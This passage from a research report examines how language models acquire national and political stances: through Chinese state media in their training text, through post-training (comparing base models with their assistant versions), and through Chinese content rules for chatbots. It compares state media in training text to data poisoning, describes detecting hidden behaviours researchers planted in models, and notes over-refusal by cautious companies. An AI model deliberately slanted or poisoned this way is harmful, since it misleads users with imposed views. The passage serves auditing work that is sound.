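Training the model on scripted news in simplified Chinese also changed its answers in other languages. After simplified Chinese, the effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, weaker in Korean, and weaker still in languages such as Russian and Spanish. English answers also became more favourable to China, though less than the Chinese ones. Waight and colleagues attribute this order to shared writing systems. Japanese uses many of the same characters as Chinese, so the two languages share tokens, and changing how a model handles a token in one language can affect the other.

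An auditor cannot rely on this order alone to tell whether Chinese text caused a stance. If it did, the stance should be stronger in Japanese than in Spanish, but large amounts of Japanese text in a commercial model's training data can weaken the stance in Japanese. The Japan Institute of International Affairs found that chatbots agreed with Beijing less often in Japanese than in English, although live web search contributed to those answers. The order also would not identify who supplied the text, because a stance that someone deliberately imposed with Chinese examples might spread through the same shared tokens.

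#### How realistic the experiment was

An anonymous reviewer for *Nature* objected that the experiment did not resemble commercial training. The reviewer argued that companies mix a little propaganda with a great deal of neutral and critical text, whereas this small model was trained almost entirely on propaganda, so the result was unsurprising. Waight and colleagues replied that state wording makes up a fairly large part of the text about Chinese leaders and institutions, and that the model had processed the state media before they trained it to answer questions. They agreed that nobody can reproduce commercial training without access to the companies.

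The reviewer is right that quantity matters. The order of training matters too, because text added late in training tends to influence a model more, and in this experiment the state media came after almost everything else. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B gave the same conclusions, so the effect is not limited to one model. But when the researchers translated the example instructions into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank. A developer that does much of its post-training in Chinese might weaken the influence of state media further. The experiment therefore shows that this text can cause a gap, but it cannot be used to predict the size of the gap in ChatGPT or Claude.

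### Chinese and English answers from commercial models

If commercial models had learned from state media in the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. For the fourth study, the researchers put 70 questions about China and 191 about other subjects to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which had come from the Chinese prompt. The assistants chose the Chinese-prompted answer 75.3% of the time on average for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for the other subjects.

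The second figure shows that GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese. The answers to the other questions still differed, but most assistants preferred the Chinese-prompted answer on some questions and the English-prompted answer on others, and the two groups roughly cancelled out.

Model judges then compared four models' answers to 828 questions about six countries. On China, they rated the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Waight and colleagues also found that answers about Russia and North Korea were more favourable in Chinese, between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time, but found no clear pattern for the United States and Britain. Chinese state media often defends friendly governments, so its influence would explain this result. A deliberate rule would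 not easily explain it, because OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to want kinder answers about North Korea in Chinese.

Questions such as "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" are blunter than most of what people ask a chatbot. The fifth study therefore used 822 prompts about Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of users' ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model tested was again more favourable in Chinese, so the gap does not depend on the researchers' own wording.

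They estimate that about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat opened with a prompt about Chinese politics. Almost half of those prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and about 30% asked for information or an opinion. WildChat's users volunteered and may not be typical, but the figures suggest that the gap can affect homework and office documents as well as answers to direct questions.

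### Press freedom in 37 countries

China could be a special case, so the last study covered 37 other countries, including Vietnam, Türkiye, Poland and Iceland. In each, at least 70% of the world's speakers of a national language live in that country, so most text in the language probably comes from one media system. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the local language and in English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

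The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in the local language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models gave the more favourable answer slightly more often in English. The pattern held when Spanish replaced English, when Chinese replaced English for every model except Claude Sonnet, and with most of five alternative measures of media freedom and censorship. It was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, perhaps because Claude tends to avoid judging political figures.

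This correlation is across 37 countries that differ in more than press freedom. All ten countries in the two least free categories lie at least partly in Asia. Ten of the eleven countries in the two freest categories are in Europe, and the other is South Africa, where the researchers used Afrikaans. Press freedom in this sample therefore varies with region, and countries with a less free press probably also tend to have lower incomes and less web text in the local language.

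The researchers' best defence is a placebo test. If models were simply more positive in languages with little text, they should also have been more positive about the United States in those languages, and in general they were not. The test cannot rule out that people in the less free countries sincerely write more warmly about their own governments. English-language reporting on those governments may also be unusually harsh, and comparing with Spanish instead helps only if Spanish-language reporting is less harsh.

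In a smaller study in the paper's supplement, Waight and colleagues asked models about vaccine schedules instead of political opinions. They asked in 56 languages at what age children should receive particular doses, and the models usually gave the American schedule. For doses that a country schedules differently from the US, GPT-4o gave the country's timing about 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and almost 17% of the time if 98% did. OpenAI probably didn't train the model to give Croatia's schedule in Croatian, so local text is the natural explanation. The effect was modest, but it supports the general mechanism, in which an institution that dominates the text in one language affects the answers in that language.

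### Results for newer models

The researchers collected the commercial models' answers between November 2023 and February 2025. Peer review took almost a year and a half, and by the time the paper appeared, the companies had "essentially retired" the models in it, according to Good Authority. The researchers therefore repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese and English comparison, and the 37-country study on models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They did not repeat the training experiment, so the only direct evidence that state media causes the shift still comes from small, older models.

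*Model Audit* reports that every commercial model tested still answered more favourably about China in Chinese than in English, although the gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose English answers already favoured China. It improved on the paper's judging by using a panel of six models from different companies instead of a single judge from the same company as the model being judged. *Cross-National Audit* again found more favourable local-language answers in countries with less press freedom.

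The replication excludes any question that a model refused in either language, because the paper's procedure sent refusals to the judge, and they usually lost the comparison. Suppose a model is equally favourable in both languages, but refuses 20% of the questions in English and none in Chinese. Its Chinese answers win half of the 80% of comparisons in which it answered in both languages, and nearly all of the other 20%. They therefore win about 60% overall, which looks like a gap in stance although none exists. Refusal rates now differ so much between models that judging refusals as answers could distort any ranking. In the 37-country study, GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%.

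Leaving out refusals also limits the comparison to questions the models were willing to answer, which may be the less sensitive ones. When a question concerned a leader outside China, the models that refused often cited a policy of not interfering. A developer's political rule may also take the form of a refusal, in which case discarding refusals would discard evidence of the rule.

### How much of the gap the text explains

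The six studies establish that state media is present in public training data, that commercial models have probably trained on it, that it can shift a model's answers, and that commercial models show the gap we would expect from such training. They don't show how much of the gap in any commercial model comes from state media. That depends on how much Chinese text the company used, what it filtered out, and what it did in post-training, all of which are unknown.

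In the training experiment, even Chinese web text that did not resemble state-coordinated media made answers about China more favourable. If a company deleted every document that did resemble it, its model would probably still have a gap. Some of the remaining text may express the sincere opinions of people who like their country or its government, and some may be favourable because censors removed the critical posts or because people were afraid to write any. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their measure catches almost none of these indirect effects of state control.

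To determine how far the Chinese state is responsible, a researcher would need to separate sincere praise from praise written out of fear or from a script, which may be impossible. An auditor looking for a stance that the developer imposed doesn't need to separate them, because any praise that a model absorbs from web text is a data prior, whatever the writers' motives.

Post-training is a more serious rival explanation for the gap. The same *Nature* reviewer thought it obvious that a model would reflect its training text. The researchers replied that models share most of their internal machinery across languages and that post-training in one language can carry over to others, so American companies' post-training might well have removed the gap. The gap evidently remained, but post-training would have widened it if it corrected the English answers more thoroughly than the Chinese ones. Bladon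 and Bent argue that post-training, not text, is the main source of models' national leanings. The commercial audits are consistent with either explanation because they compare only finished assistants.

Translating Chinese questions into English behind the scenes could hide the gap between languages without fully removing the influence of Chinese state media, which also shifted the English answers in the experiment. Waight and colleagues warn that extensive fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) could also hide the gap without removing the influence. If a company trains its model to give the same answer in both languages, that answer could be close to the old English one, close to the old Chinese one or somewhere between, and the gap would be zero in each case. An auditor who sees a gap close between two versions of a model should therefore check which language's answers changed.

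Gaps of this kind are currently normal even in models from companies with no evident wish to please Beijing, so a similar gap in a model whose developer is suspected of imposing a stance would not be evidence that it did.

### What the state intended and what the developer chose

As the first section explained, a stance learned from scripted news can be a data prior even though the government meant the news to influence readers, because nobody chose that stance for the model. The official who sent out the script may not have had language models in mind, and the engineer who later downloaded it as part of a web crawl may never have thought about the Communist Party.

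Waight and colleagues compare this to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text to change a model, but note that their mechanism does not require such intent. Ordinary economics may be enough to skew the training data. State outlets often publish without a paywall because they do not depend on subscribers, while independent newspapers charge for access, and some are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data. The government's view then makes up a growing share of the text that is free to collect.

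Good Authority reports no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence language models, but expects them to try. Stances that result from such attempts would count as imposed, even if the articles governments wrote to influence models were identical to those they used to write for human readers. Because the model's answers would be the same in both cases, evidence of the change in intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as a leaked instruction to officials or a network of websites that crawlers can read but hardly anyone visits.

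The developer's role can change in a similar way. Now that the research is public, a company that trains on Chinese web text has reason to know that the text contains state media. If the company leaves the state media in because filtering is expensive, it has been careless about the stance but has not chosen it. But it has imposed the stance if it keeps the same text because favourable answers will help it do business in China.

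## Comparing models before and after post-training

An auditor who compares answers in two languages has to guess at which stage a stance entered the model. Comparing a base model with the assistant its developer made from it is more direct. Both learned from the same web text, so a difference between their answers comes either from post-training or from how well each can perform the test.

In the first section's sum, treat the two versions as two models and subtract the base model's score from the post-trained model's score on the same question in the same language. T and L cancel because they are the same for every model. A slanted translation cancels too, if both versions react to it alike. What is left is:

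shift(*l*) = change in M + change in D(*l*) + noise

D averages to zero over the languages, so the average shift estimates the change in M, which a language gap cannot reveal.

This method detects only stances introduced during post-training. If someone slanted the text used to train the base model, both versions will have the stance and the shift between them may be close to zero. An auditor also needs access to the base model, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base versions of their commercial chatbots. Researchers have therefore worked mostly with small models whose weights anyone can download.

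### Seven pairs of models

Bladon and Bent compared seven such pairs, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three came from Western companies (Mistral in France, Meta and Google in the United States) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). The test used 79 short descriptions of disputes, with blanks for the names of two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A claims a navigation error, and B says the incursion was deliberate. The researchers filled the blanks with all 28 pairings of eight countries and ran the test in English, French and Chinese.

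Each type of dispute had one version in which the first country was the aggressor and another in which it was the defender. The researchers also swapped the order of the countries and averaged the results to cancel out any bias toward the first option. Finally, they asked about each dispute twice, once for which country acted more justifiably and once for which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China the first time and its opponent the second time, while a model that is biased toward the letter A or influenced by some word in the story will tend to pick the same country both times.

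The main results cover only the 31 disputes on which the answers flipped in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. The effects went in the same direction under a looser threshold, which kept 75 of the 79 disputes. This selection may enlarge the scores slightly because it favours disputes on which models have clear preferences.

The table gives the English scores for China, in log-odds, for the four Chinese pairs.

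| Model | Base | Post-trained | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven families, all but Yi, therefore shifted in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's country or region.

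### Qwen 2.5 in two languages

A language gap can mislead an auditor. Qwen's base model, for example, scored −0.02 in Chinese, which was 0.13 higher than its score in English.

| Qwen 2.5 | English | Chinese | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.15 | −0.02 | +0.13 |
| Post-trained | +2.91 | +1.92 | −0.99 |
| Shift | +3.06 | +1.94 | −1.12 |

In English, the odds of siding with China were about 0.86 to 1 for the base model and about 18 to 1 for the post-trained model, so post-training multiplied the odds by about 21 (e^3.06 ≈ 21.3). The paper's abstract gives an 18-fold change, which matches the final score of +2.91 but doesn't account for the base model's slight lean the other way. In Chinese, post-training multiplied the odds by about 7.

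The post-trained model is less pro-Chinese in Chinese than in English, so a search for models that turn pro-Chinese in Chinese would miss it, even though it is the most pro-Chinese model in the study. Comparing it with the base model reveals the shift that this search would miss. The average shift across the two languages, which is the change in M, is +2.50, while the change in D is only +0.56 in English and −0.56 in Chinese.

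Bladon and Bent suggest that Qwen's English score was already so high that Chinese could not raise it further. That would explain equal scores in the two languages better than it explains a Chinese score a whole point lower. Qwen's score also fell when they put only the story or only the question into Chinese, and it was 2.02 lower in French than in English. Post-training mainly on English examples would produce a lean that is strongest in English, but the study did not test this.

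### How strong the national pattern is

Seven families is a very small sample. If each shift were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A t-test, which also takes the size of the shifts into account, gives p = 0.032. That result depends partly on GLM. Without it, the same t-test on the published shifts gives p ≈ 0.07. Unlike the other six base models, GLM's had strong preferences between countries before post-training, and Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on examples of the kind used for assistants.

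The scoring method mattered as much as the choice of models. As the first section described, Yi's habit of opening with a bracket made a move away from China look like a move towards it. If the researchers had not corrected for this, all seven families would have fitted the pattern, and the p-value for the coin-toss test would have been 0.016 instead of 0.125. GLM's assistant almost always began its answer with a line break, so the letters A and B together had a probability of about three in a hundred million. When the researchers supplied the line break and read the next fragment, their combined probability was at least 91%. An auditor who relied on the first reading would have called GLM's behaviour a refusal.

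For the Western models, the developer's "direction" means only away from China, not towards the developer's own country. Mistral's assistant scored −1.46 for France in English, a result that a French company is unlikely to have wanted. In French it scored +0.45, a rise of 1.91 and the study's clearest case of a language bringing out a preference for the developer's country. In the paper's text, this is described as the only positive score for France after post-training, but one of the paper's tables lists five other models with positive scores in French, including Google's Gemma at +0.57. Mistral stands out for the size of its shift, but even that is uncertain because the model gave the two permitted letters only 9% of its probability in English, compared with 60% in French.

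All seven base models scored below zero for China in English. Post-training made the scores of the three Western models and Yi more negative, possibly by strengthening a slight bias they had learned from web text. That cannot explain the change in Qwen, whose score went from near zero to strongly positive. Baichuan's score also crossed zero, but its final value is not statistically different from neutral. The evidence that post-training can create a national preference, rather than strengthen an existing one, therefore comes mainly from Qwen.

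Other tests do not show models siding with their developers' countries. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) used United Nations votes to place models on a common scale with the five permanent members of the Security Council. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were farther from the United States than from any of the other four, and DeepSeek was closest to France. One explanation the study offers is that models endorse the humanitarian and cooperative language of UN resolutions, regardless of the strategy of their developer's government. If so, post-training could push a model towards its developer's country on a question about blame and away from it on a vote about development aid.

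### What kind of preference Qwen acquired

Qwen favoured China on every type of dispute, from +0.54 on technology controls to +4.95 on sovereignty. Its scores averaged +3.10 on politically heated types and +3.09 on procedural ones, such as airspace and trade. A list of rules about forbidden topics would probably not produce such similar averages. The opponent mattered more than whether the dispute was heated or procedural. Qwen's score for China was +4.39 against Japan and +4.34 against the United States, but only +0.78 against Indonesia.

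The preference also appeared when Bladon and Bent repeated the test with invented country names. Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest (+0.88) and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest (−1.03), while Mistral rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral. Because the countries were invented, the models must have been reacting to what the names suggest rather than to facts about real countries.

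Telling Qwen to "answer as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved" reduced the preference without removing it. On the question of who acted more justifiably, its score fell from +3.09 to +1.37, which lowered the odds from about 22:1 to about 4:1. On the reversed question, the score weakened from −3.11 to −1.99. A user who asks for neutrality would therefore still get slanted judgments, at least when the model has to answer with a single letter.

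The effect was much smaller when Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing. In 60 such answers, it chose China almost exactly as often as the opponent. It tended to choose whichever country came second and to write a justification for that choice. The probabilities at the moment of choosing still favoured China, but by +0.84 instead of +2.91. The forced choice is therefore better at revealing a lean in the model's probabilities than at predicting what a user would read. For six of the seven assistants, the lean had the same sign before and after reasoning. The exception, Baichuan, was close to neutral both times.

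### Training a stance in English

Bladon and Bent observed the results of post-training that companies had already done. To see how a stance spreads between languages, a researcher has to train a model to adopt one. Weeber and colleagues did this because they had found few differences between the opinions models expressed in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, which had two possible explanations. A model might have one set of opinions that it uses in every language, or a separate set for each language that happens to agree with the others. If changing the opinions in English also changed them in the other four languages, the first explanation would be more likely.

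The researchers began with 15 assistants and 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Each model answered every statement in 72 wordings, 30 times per wording, which comes to 516,240 answers per model and language. Six models were stable enough to keep, and they retrained two of them, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers used *direct preference optimisation*, a common form of post-training. Each training example pairs a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The researchers built the prompts from 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements in election manifestos written in English. They presented each statement with the answer options in both orders, which gave 20,000 examples. To push a model to the right, they marked agreement with right-wing statements and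 disagreement with left-wing ones as preferred. To push it to the left, they reversed these preferences. Half of the preferred answers were agreement and half disagreement, so a model could not succeed just by learning to agree.

Both models moved in the intended direction on most issues, by almost the same amount in all five languages. The shift to the right was larger because the models had started on the left. After training, the languages differed significantly on only one of the eight policy issues, the welfare state, and only in the right-trained Llama. The new leanings also appeared when the models wrote short opinion pieces, so the training had changed more than their questionnaire answers.

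The paper's appendix qualifies this result. After training, fewer answers could be read as clear agreement or disagreement, and the drop was larger in languages other than English.

| Language | Valid answers before | Valid answers after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| German | 95.5% | 89.7% |
| Spanish | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| French | 98.1% | 86.5% |
| Italian | 97.8% | 90.7% |

The "before" figures average six models and the "after" figures average the four retrained versions, so part of the fall may come from the different mix of models. Weeber and colleagues also suggest that the retrained models may have refused more often or replied in English to questions in other languages. Whatever the cause, the near-uniform shift was measured only in the answers that remained readable. Finding no significant difference between languages does not prove that the shifts were equal.

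Ordinary post-training may have a weaker effect. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' values through the stages of post-training and found that *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, largely sets them. Training on widely used preference data then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. Preference data that the researchers built to have a wide gap in values could override what fine-tuning had taught. Weeber and colleagues' pairs had the widest possible gap, since the two answers were opposites, so their experiment resembles a deliberate attempt to impose a stance more than a company's routine training for politeness.

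### Transfer to distant languages

The five languages in that experiment are closely related or have long been in contact, and all have plenty of web text. Weeber and colleagues warn that results might differ for Chinese or Arabic. They cite an experiment by Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, who trained models further in Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian and tested their cultural values in twelve languages. The changes varied among the test languages, but not systematically between Western and non-Western ones, and the choice of training language made little difference.

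Newer evidence on distant languages is less direct. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied twelve "Chinese Social Values", such as patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They had DeepSeek write dilemmas based on topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party newspaper, each with one choice that upheld a value and one that sacrificed it. They recorded the model's internal activity for both kinds of choice and took the average difference as the direction of that value. Adding this direction to the model's activity while it answered, a technique called *steering*, made the model favour the value more. Directions derived from Chinese text also worked in English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

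This suggests that the four models represent such values similarly across very different languages, which would help a trained stance spread between them. But steering acts at run time and leaves the weights unchanged, so the result does not show that training would have the same effect. The values also don't represent a contested stance well, because the alternative to each was usually short-term or personal gain. Steering a model towards honesty and friendliness may not have made it express anything particularly Chinese. Before any steering, most of the models' scores were already between 80 and 95 on a scale that appears to run to 100.

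An audit of three retrained versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B gives reason to doubt that transfer is always even. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, asked Gemma and its three descendants how probable they considered each side of ten disputes about Ukraine, including whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation and whether the massacre at Bucha happened. Other developers had adapted Lapa and MamayLM to Ukrainian and Saiga to Russian. When Kamińska and Klynina asked in Russian for a careful analysis, the models gave these average probabilities to the position that contradicts the Russian government's account:

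| Model | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Saiga (adapted to Russian) | 78% |
| MamayLM (adapted to Ukrainian) | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 (starting point) | 70% |
| Lapa (adapted to Ukrainian) | 50.5% |

Lapa, the model that a Ukrainian user might trust most, was the least resistant to Russian claims. It fell below the average of the four models by 9.5 points in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18.5 in Russian, where the gap was almost twice as large as in English.

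Kamińska and Klynina guess that Lapa's training text was mostly literary and everyday Ukrainian, while Saiga's included Russian journalism that refutes the official story. They did not examine either set of text. The scores also depend on the prompt. With a conversational wording in Russian, MamayLM's score dropped from 8.5 points above the average to just below it. Lapa scored lowest with both wordings, so its result is more dependable than MamayLM's.

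### Text or post-training

Bladon and Bent's title attributes the bias to "the humans, not the data". In the opposite case, described in the previous section, further training on Chinese state media made a Llama model more favourable to China. On domestic politics, the strongest evidence that bias comes from training text involves models whose developers published their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the English training text of three such models and classified the documents by political leaning and by their position on eight policy issues. They then put the same 239 voting-advice statements to the models.

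Ceron and colleagues could follow every stage of training for one of the three models, OLMo 3. The base model already leaned the same way on the eight issues as the later versions did. Its stances correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with those in its base training text, where 1 would be a perfect match. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's stances correlated at 0.96 with those in the fine-tuning examples. The researchers conclude that the model's stances already match those in its training text before post-training.

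However, the correlation does not measure how strong a stance is. If post-training doubled all of a model's leanings, its correlation with the text would not change. Post-training may have amplified OLMo's leanings somewhat, because left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in its fine-tuning examples, compared with about 1.7 to 1 in its base training text. The correlation is also a poor way to identify which text a stance came from. The stances in the collections of web text that Ceron and colleagues studied correlated with each other at 0.96 on average, so a base model would probably match a collection it was not trained on almost as well as its own training text.

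The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Ceron and colleagues found that base models have the same pattern of leanings as assistants, but weaker and less consistent, while Bladon and Bent found base models close to neutral. A faint lean that post-training strengthens would produce both results. The studies' different questions could also explain the gap, since a model can learn from American and European web pages that free childcare is good without learning who is to blame for an invented airspace incident.

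That difference in subject matters even more in the comparison with the state media study. Bladon and Bent left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Hong Kong, the origins of COVID-19 and semiconductor policy because they wanted disputes in which any two countries could swap places. Waight and colleagues asked about China's leaders and institutions, the subjects on which state media wording is most common. A base model could be neutral about who should apologise for a border skirmish and still have absorbed much praise for the Communist Party from its training data.

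#### Can a base model take the test?

A base model continues text and has not learned to answer questions. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted letters a combined probability of 0.04%, so its score means very little. The other six base models gave them at least 99%, which shows that they recognised the multiple-choice format. But a model can do that and still divide its probability between the letters without connecting them to the story. It would then look neutral whatever it had learned about China.

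Bladon and Bent reply that the test clearly works on Qwen, since the post-trained version shows a strong preference. But the test might still fail on the base model, because post-training teaches a model to answer questions. They concede that they cannot tell whether post-training installed a preference or made an existing one measurable, though they think Qwen's result suggests that it installed one. A fairer test would give both versions a task that base models do well, such as continuing the opening of a news report, and score the continuations.

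A forced choice between two countries also cannot show whether post-training made a model more willing to stay neutral. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) tested models on a benchmark of 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. Models could support a post, oppose it, remain neutral or say they were not sure. The researchers discarded cases in which different prompts produced contradictory stances. An auditor could offer the same four options to each pair of base and post-trained models.

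Another way around the problem is to compare the models' internal activity. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained the Qwen 2.5 base model to reproduce the internal activity of its post-trained version on ordinary prompts, then measured where the two still differed. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the difference for the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics was about five standard deviations above the norm. In a matching pair of Llama 2 models, the difference for the same group was below average, so the Qwen result is not a general effect of post-training.

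This test covers subjects that Bladon and Bent excluded, and it does not require the base model to answer anything. It shows that Alibaba's post-training changed how Qwen processes those subjects, but not whether, or in which direction, the model's stance moved. Learning to refuse such questions could produce a similar signal. The signal was also far weaker than for most of the hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in other models for the same study, and it was weaker still in a DeepSeek model.

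#### Evidence for text in the base models

Bladon and Bent's own data contain a small sign that training text influences the models' answers. All seven base models scored higher for China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81, which is the pattern that favourable Chinese web text should produce. If the direction of each difference were random, all seven would match only one time in 64. However, two of the figures come from the unreliable Mistral and GLM base models, and a slant in the Chinese translation could have moved every model the same way.

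Post-training did not clearly widen that gap, which averaged about 0.3 in the base models and 0.5 in the assistants, a difference well within chance (p = 0.66). Individual models changed a great deal, in both directions. The shared effect of Chinese (L in the sum) was already present before post-training, which mainly changed how far each model favoured China in every language (M). If larger models behave the same way, training text and post-training would both shape an answer, each explaining a different part of it.

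### Uniform transfer as a possible mark

Weeber and colleagues trained models in English and found nearly the same shift in answers across five languages. In the state media experiment, Chinese text changed the Chinese answers more than the English ones. An auditor might therefore suspect that post-training imposed a stance if it is equally strong in every language, and that the stance came from training text if it is strongest in one.

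The evidence is too limited to support such a rule, because the two experiments differ in how similar the languages are as well as in the kind of training. English and Spanish share an alphabet and many words, and a stance trained with preference pairs might still fade between English and Chinese. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to train the same stance into copies of one model, using documents for one and preference pairs for another, and test each copy in languages both similar to and distant from the training language.

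The absolute level of a stance is a poor guide to whether it was imposed. The models that Weeber and colleagues tested gave much the same answers in all five languages before any political training, so web text can also produce uniform opinions. The shift from the base model, measured separately in each language, is more informative. Qwen's shift was +3.06 in English and +1.94 in Chinese. Both shifts are large and positive, as one would expect if post-training changed a preference that the two languages share. The difference in size is not strong evidence against an imposed stance, since a developer could train a stance in one language and only part of it might carry over to the other.

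If a model's answers shift in the same way across languages after post-training, that would at best suggest that the shift arose during post-training. It would not show that the developer intended it, because the effects of training for politeness or caution might spread between languages just as easily as those of a political instruction.

### Post-training effects without intent

As the first section noted, a developer can shift a model's view of a country unintentionally. Bladon and Bent say their data cannot show whether a shift was deliberate or a side effect. They also cannot tell which step of post-training caused it, because the companies do not publish enough detail. Haselhorst and colleagues say the same of their own comparison, which shows only that the difference on Chinese topics arose in Qwen's post-training.

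The direction of a shift is not a reliable guide to the developer's purpose. Lapa's developers adapted it for Ukrainian users and presumably did not want to make it more receptive to Russian claims, but an auditor who knew only the scores could have mistaken it for a Russian project. The same caution applies to models that shift in the expected direction. Chinese content law gives Alibaba a motive to control Qwen's answers about the Party, but less obviously a motive to have Qwen side with "Zhaodong" in a dispute between invented countries. A general preference for Chinese-sounding names could come from the opinions of the people who wrote the training examples, or from a deliberate policy of presenting China well that had wider effects than anyone planned.

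All three Western assistants moved away from China, and it is unlikely that Mistral, Meta and Google each told their staff to make this happen. Shared assumptions among raters, or similar example answers, would be enough to explain the shift without political orders. If such assumptions can move Western models, they can also move Chinese ones, so the direction of Qwen's shift alone is weak evidence of a political mandate. The unusual size of Qwen's shift needs an explanation specific to Alibaba, though not necessarily a political one.

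Access to the versions between the base model and the assistant would help an auditor work out why a stance changed. OLMo's developers publish intermediate versions and much of the post-training data, so an auditor can see at which step a stance changes and read the training examples from that step. If the examples reward siding with one country, someone chose or at least accepted training the model that way. If the stance changes even though no example mentions the country, a side effect is the better explanation.

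## Audits of models built under Chinese content rules

Models built under Chinese content rules give auditors of imposed stances their best available *positive control*, a sample known to contain what a test is meant to detect. If a test finds nothing in such a sample, auditors can't trust its negative results elsewhere. Few positive controls exist because companies rarely disclose what they trained a model to say about politics. The Chinese government, however, has published a content mandate for chatbots, inspects the companies that must follow it and can suspend services that don't comply.

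Models built under Chinese content rules are an imperfect control because the Chinese government also shapes much of the web text from which models learn. A Chinese model's training data and the rules therefore tend to push its answers in the same direction. The published rules list kinds of forbidden content but don't specify what a model should say about Taiwan or Tiananmen, so an auditor knows that the rules exist but not how each company responded to them.

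### What the rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires chatbots and similar services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of ideals such as patriotism and harmony. It forbids content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, endangers national security, harms "the nation's image" or undermines national unity and social stability. It also forbids material that many other countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred. Almost any criticism of the government could harm the nation's image, so companies have to guess where the limit is. A cautious company will therefore refuse more than the regulator requires.

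Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Under Article 2, the Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. But if a company trains one model for everybody, its restrictions will also apply to foreign users.

Other articles regulate nearly every stage at which a stance can enter a model. Article 7 sets conditions for training data, and Article 8 requires clear labelling rules and training for the people who label it. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, retrain the model and report the matter. Article 19 requires companies to explain their training data and labelling rules to inspectors. An outside auditor would most like to see this information, but the same article requires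 inspectors to keep commercial secrets confidential. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, with prosecution where someone has committed a crime.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) describes how the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, enforces the Measures. The regulator reported that 238 services completed the filing process in 2024. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment report that the regulator's teams audit models with a strong focus on "appropriate" answers to politically sensitive questions. After a campaign in 2025, the regulator announced that Baichuan had dropped questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages, and that the security company 360 had improved the software it uses to block politically sensitive and pornographic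 content.

The 360 example concerns a filter, but Baichuan changed the text its models learn from. A stance that results from this choice is imposed, even though the model learns it in the same way as a data prior.

Later documents are more specific. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a set of safety requirements that includes a keyword library, a bank of questions for testing a model's output and another for testing its refusals. A developer preparing for such a test has good reason to train its model to give stock replies on the subjects covered. In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and China's standards agency issued a national standard on the same subject, which took effect that November. The introduction to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), says it is doubtful that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter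 parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu tested whether models from China withhold more political information than models from elsewhere, using four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025. Their 145 questions came from three records of what the Chinese government suppresses or would like to suppress: events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports on China, and pages of Chinese Wikipedia that the government had blocked individually.

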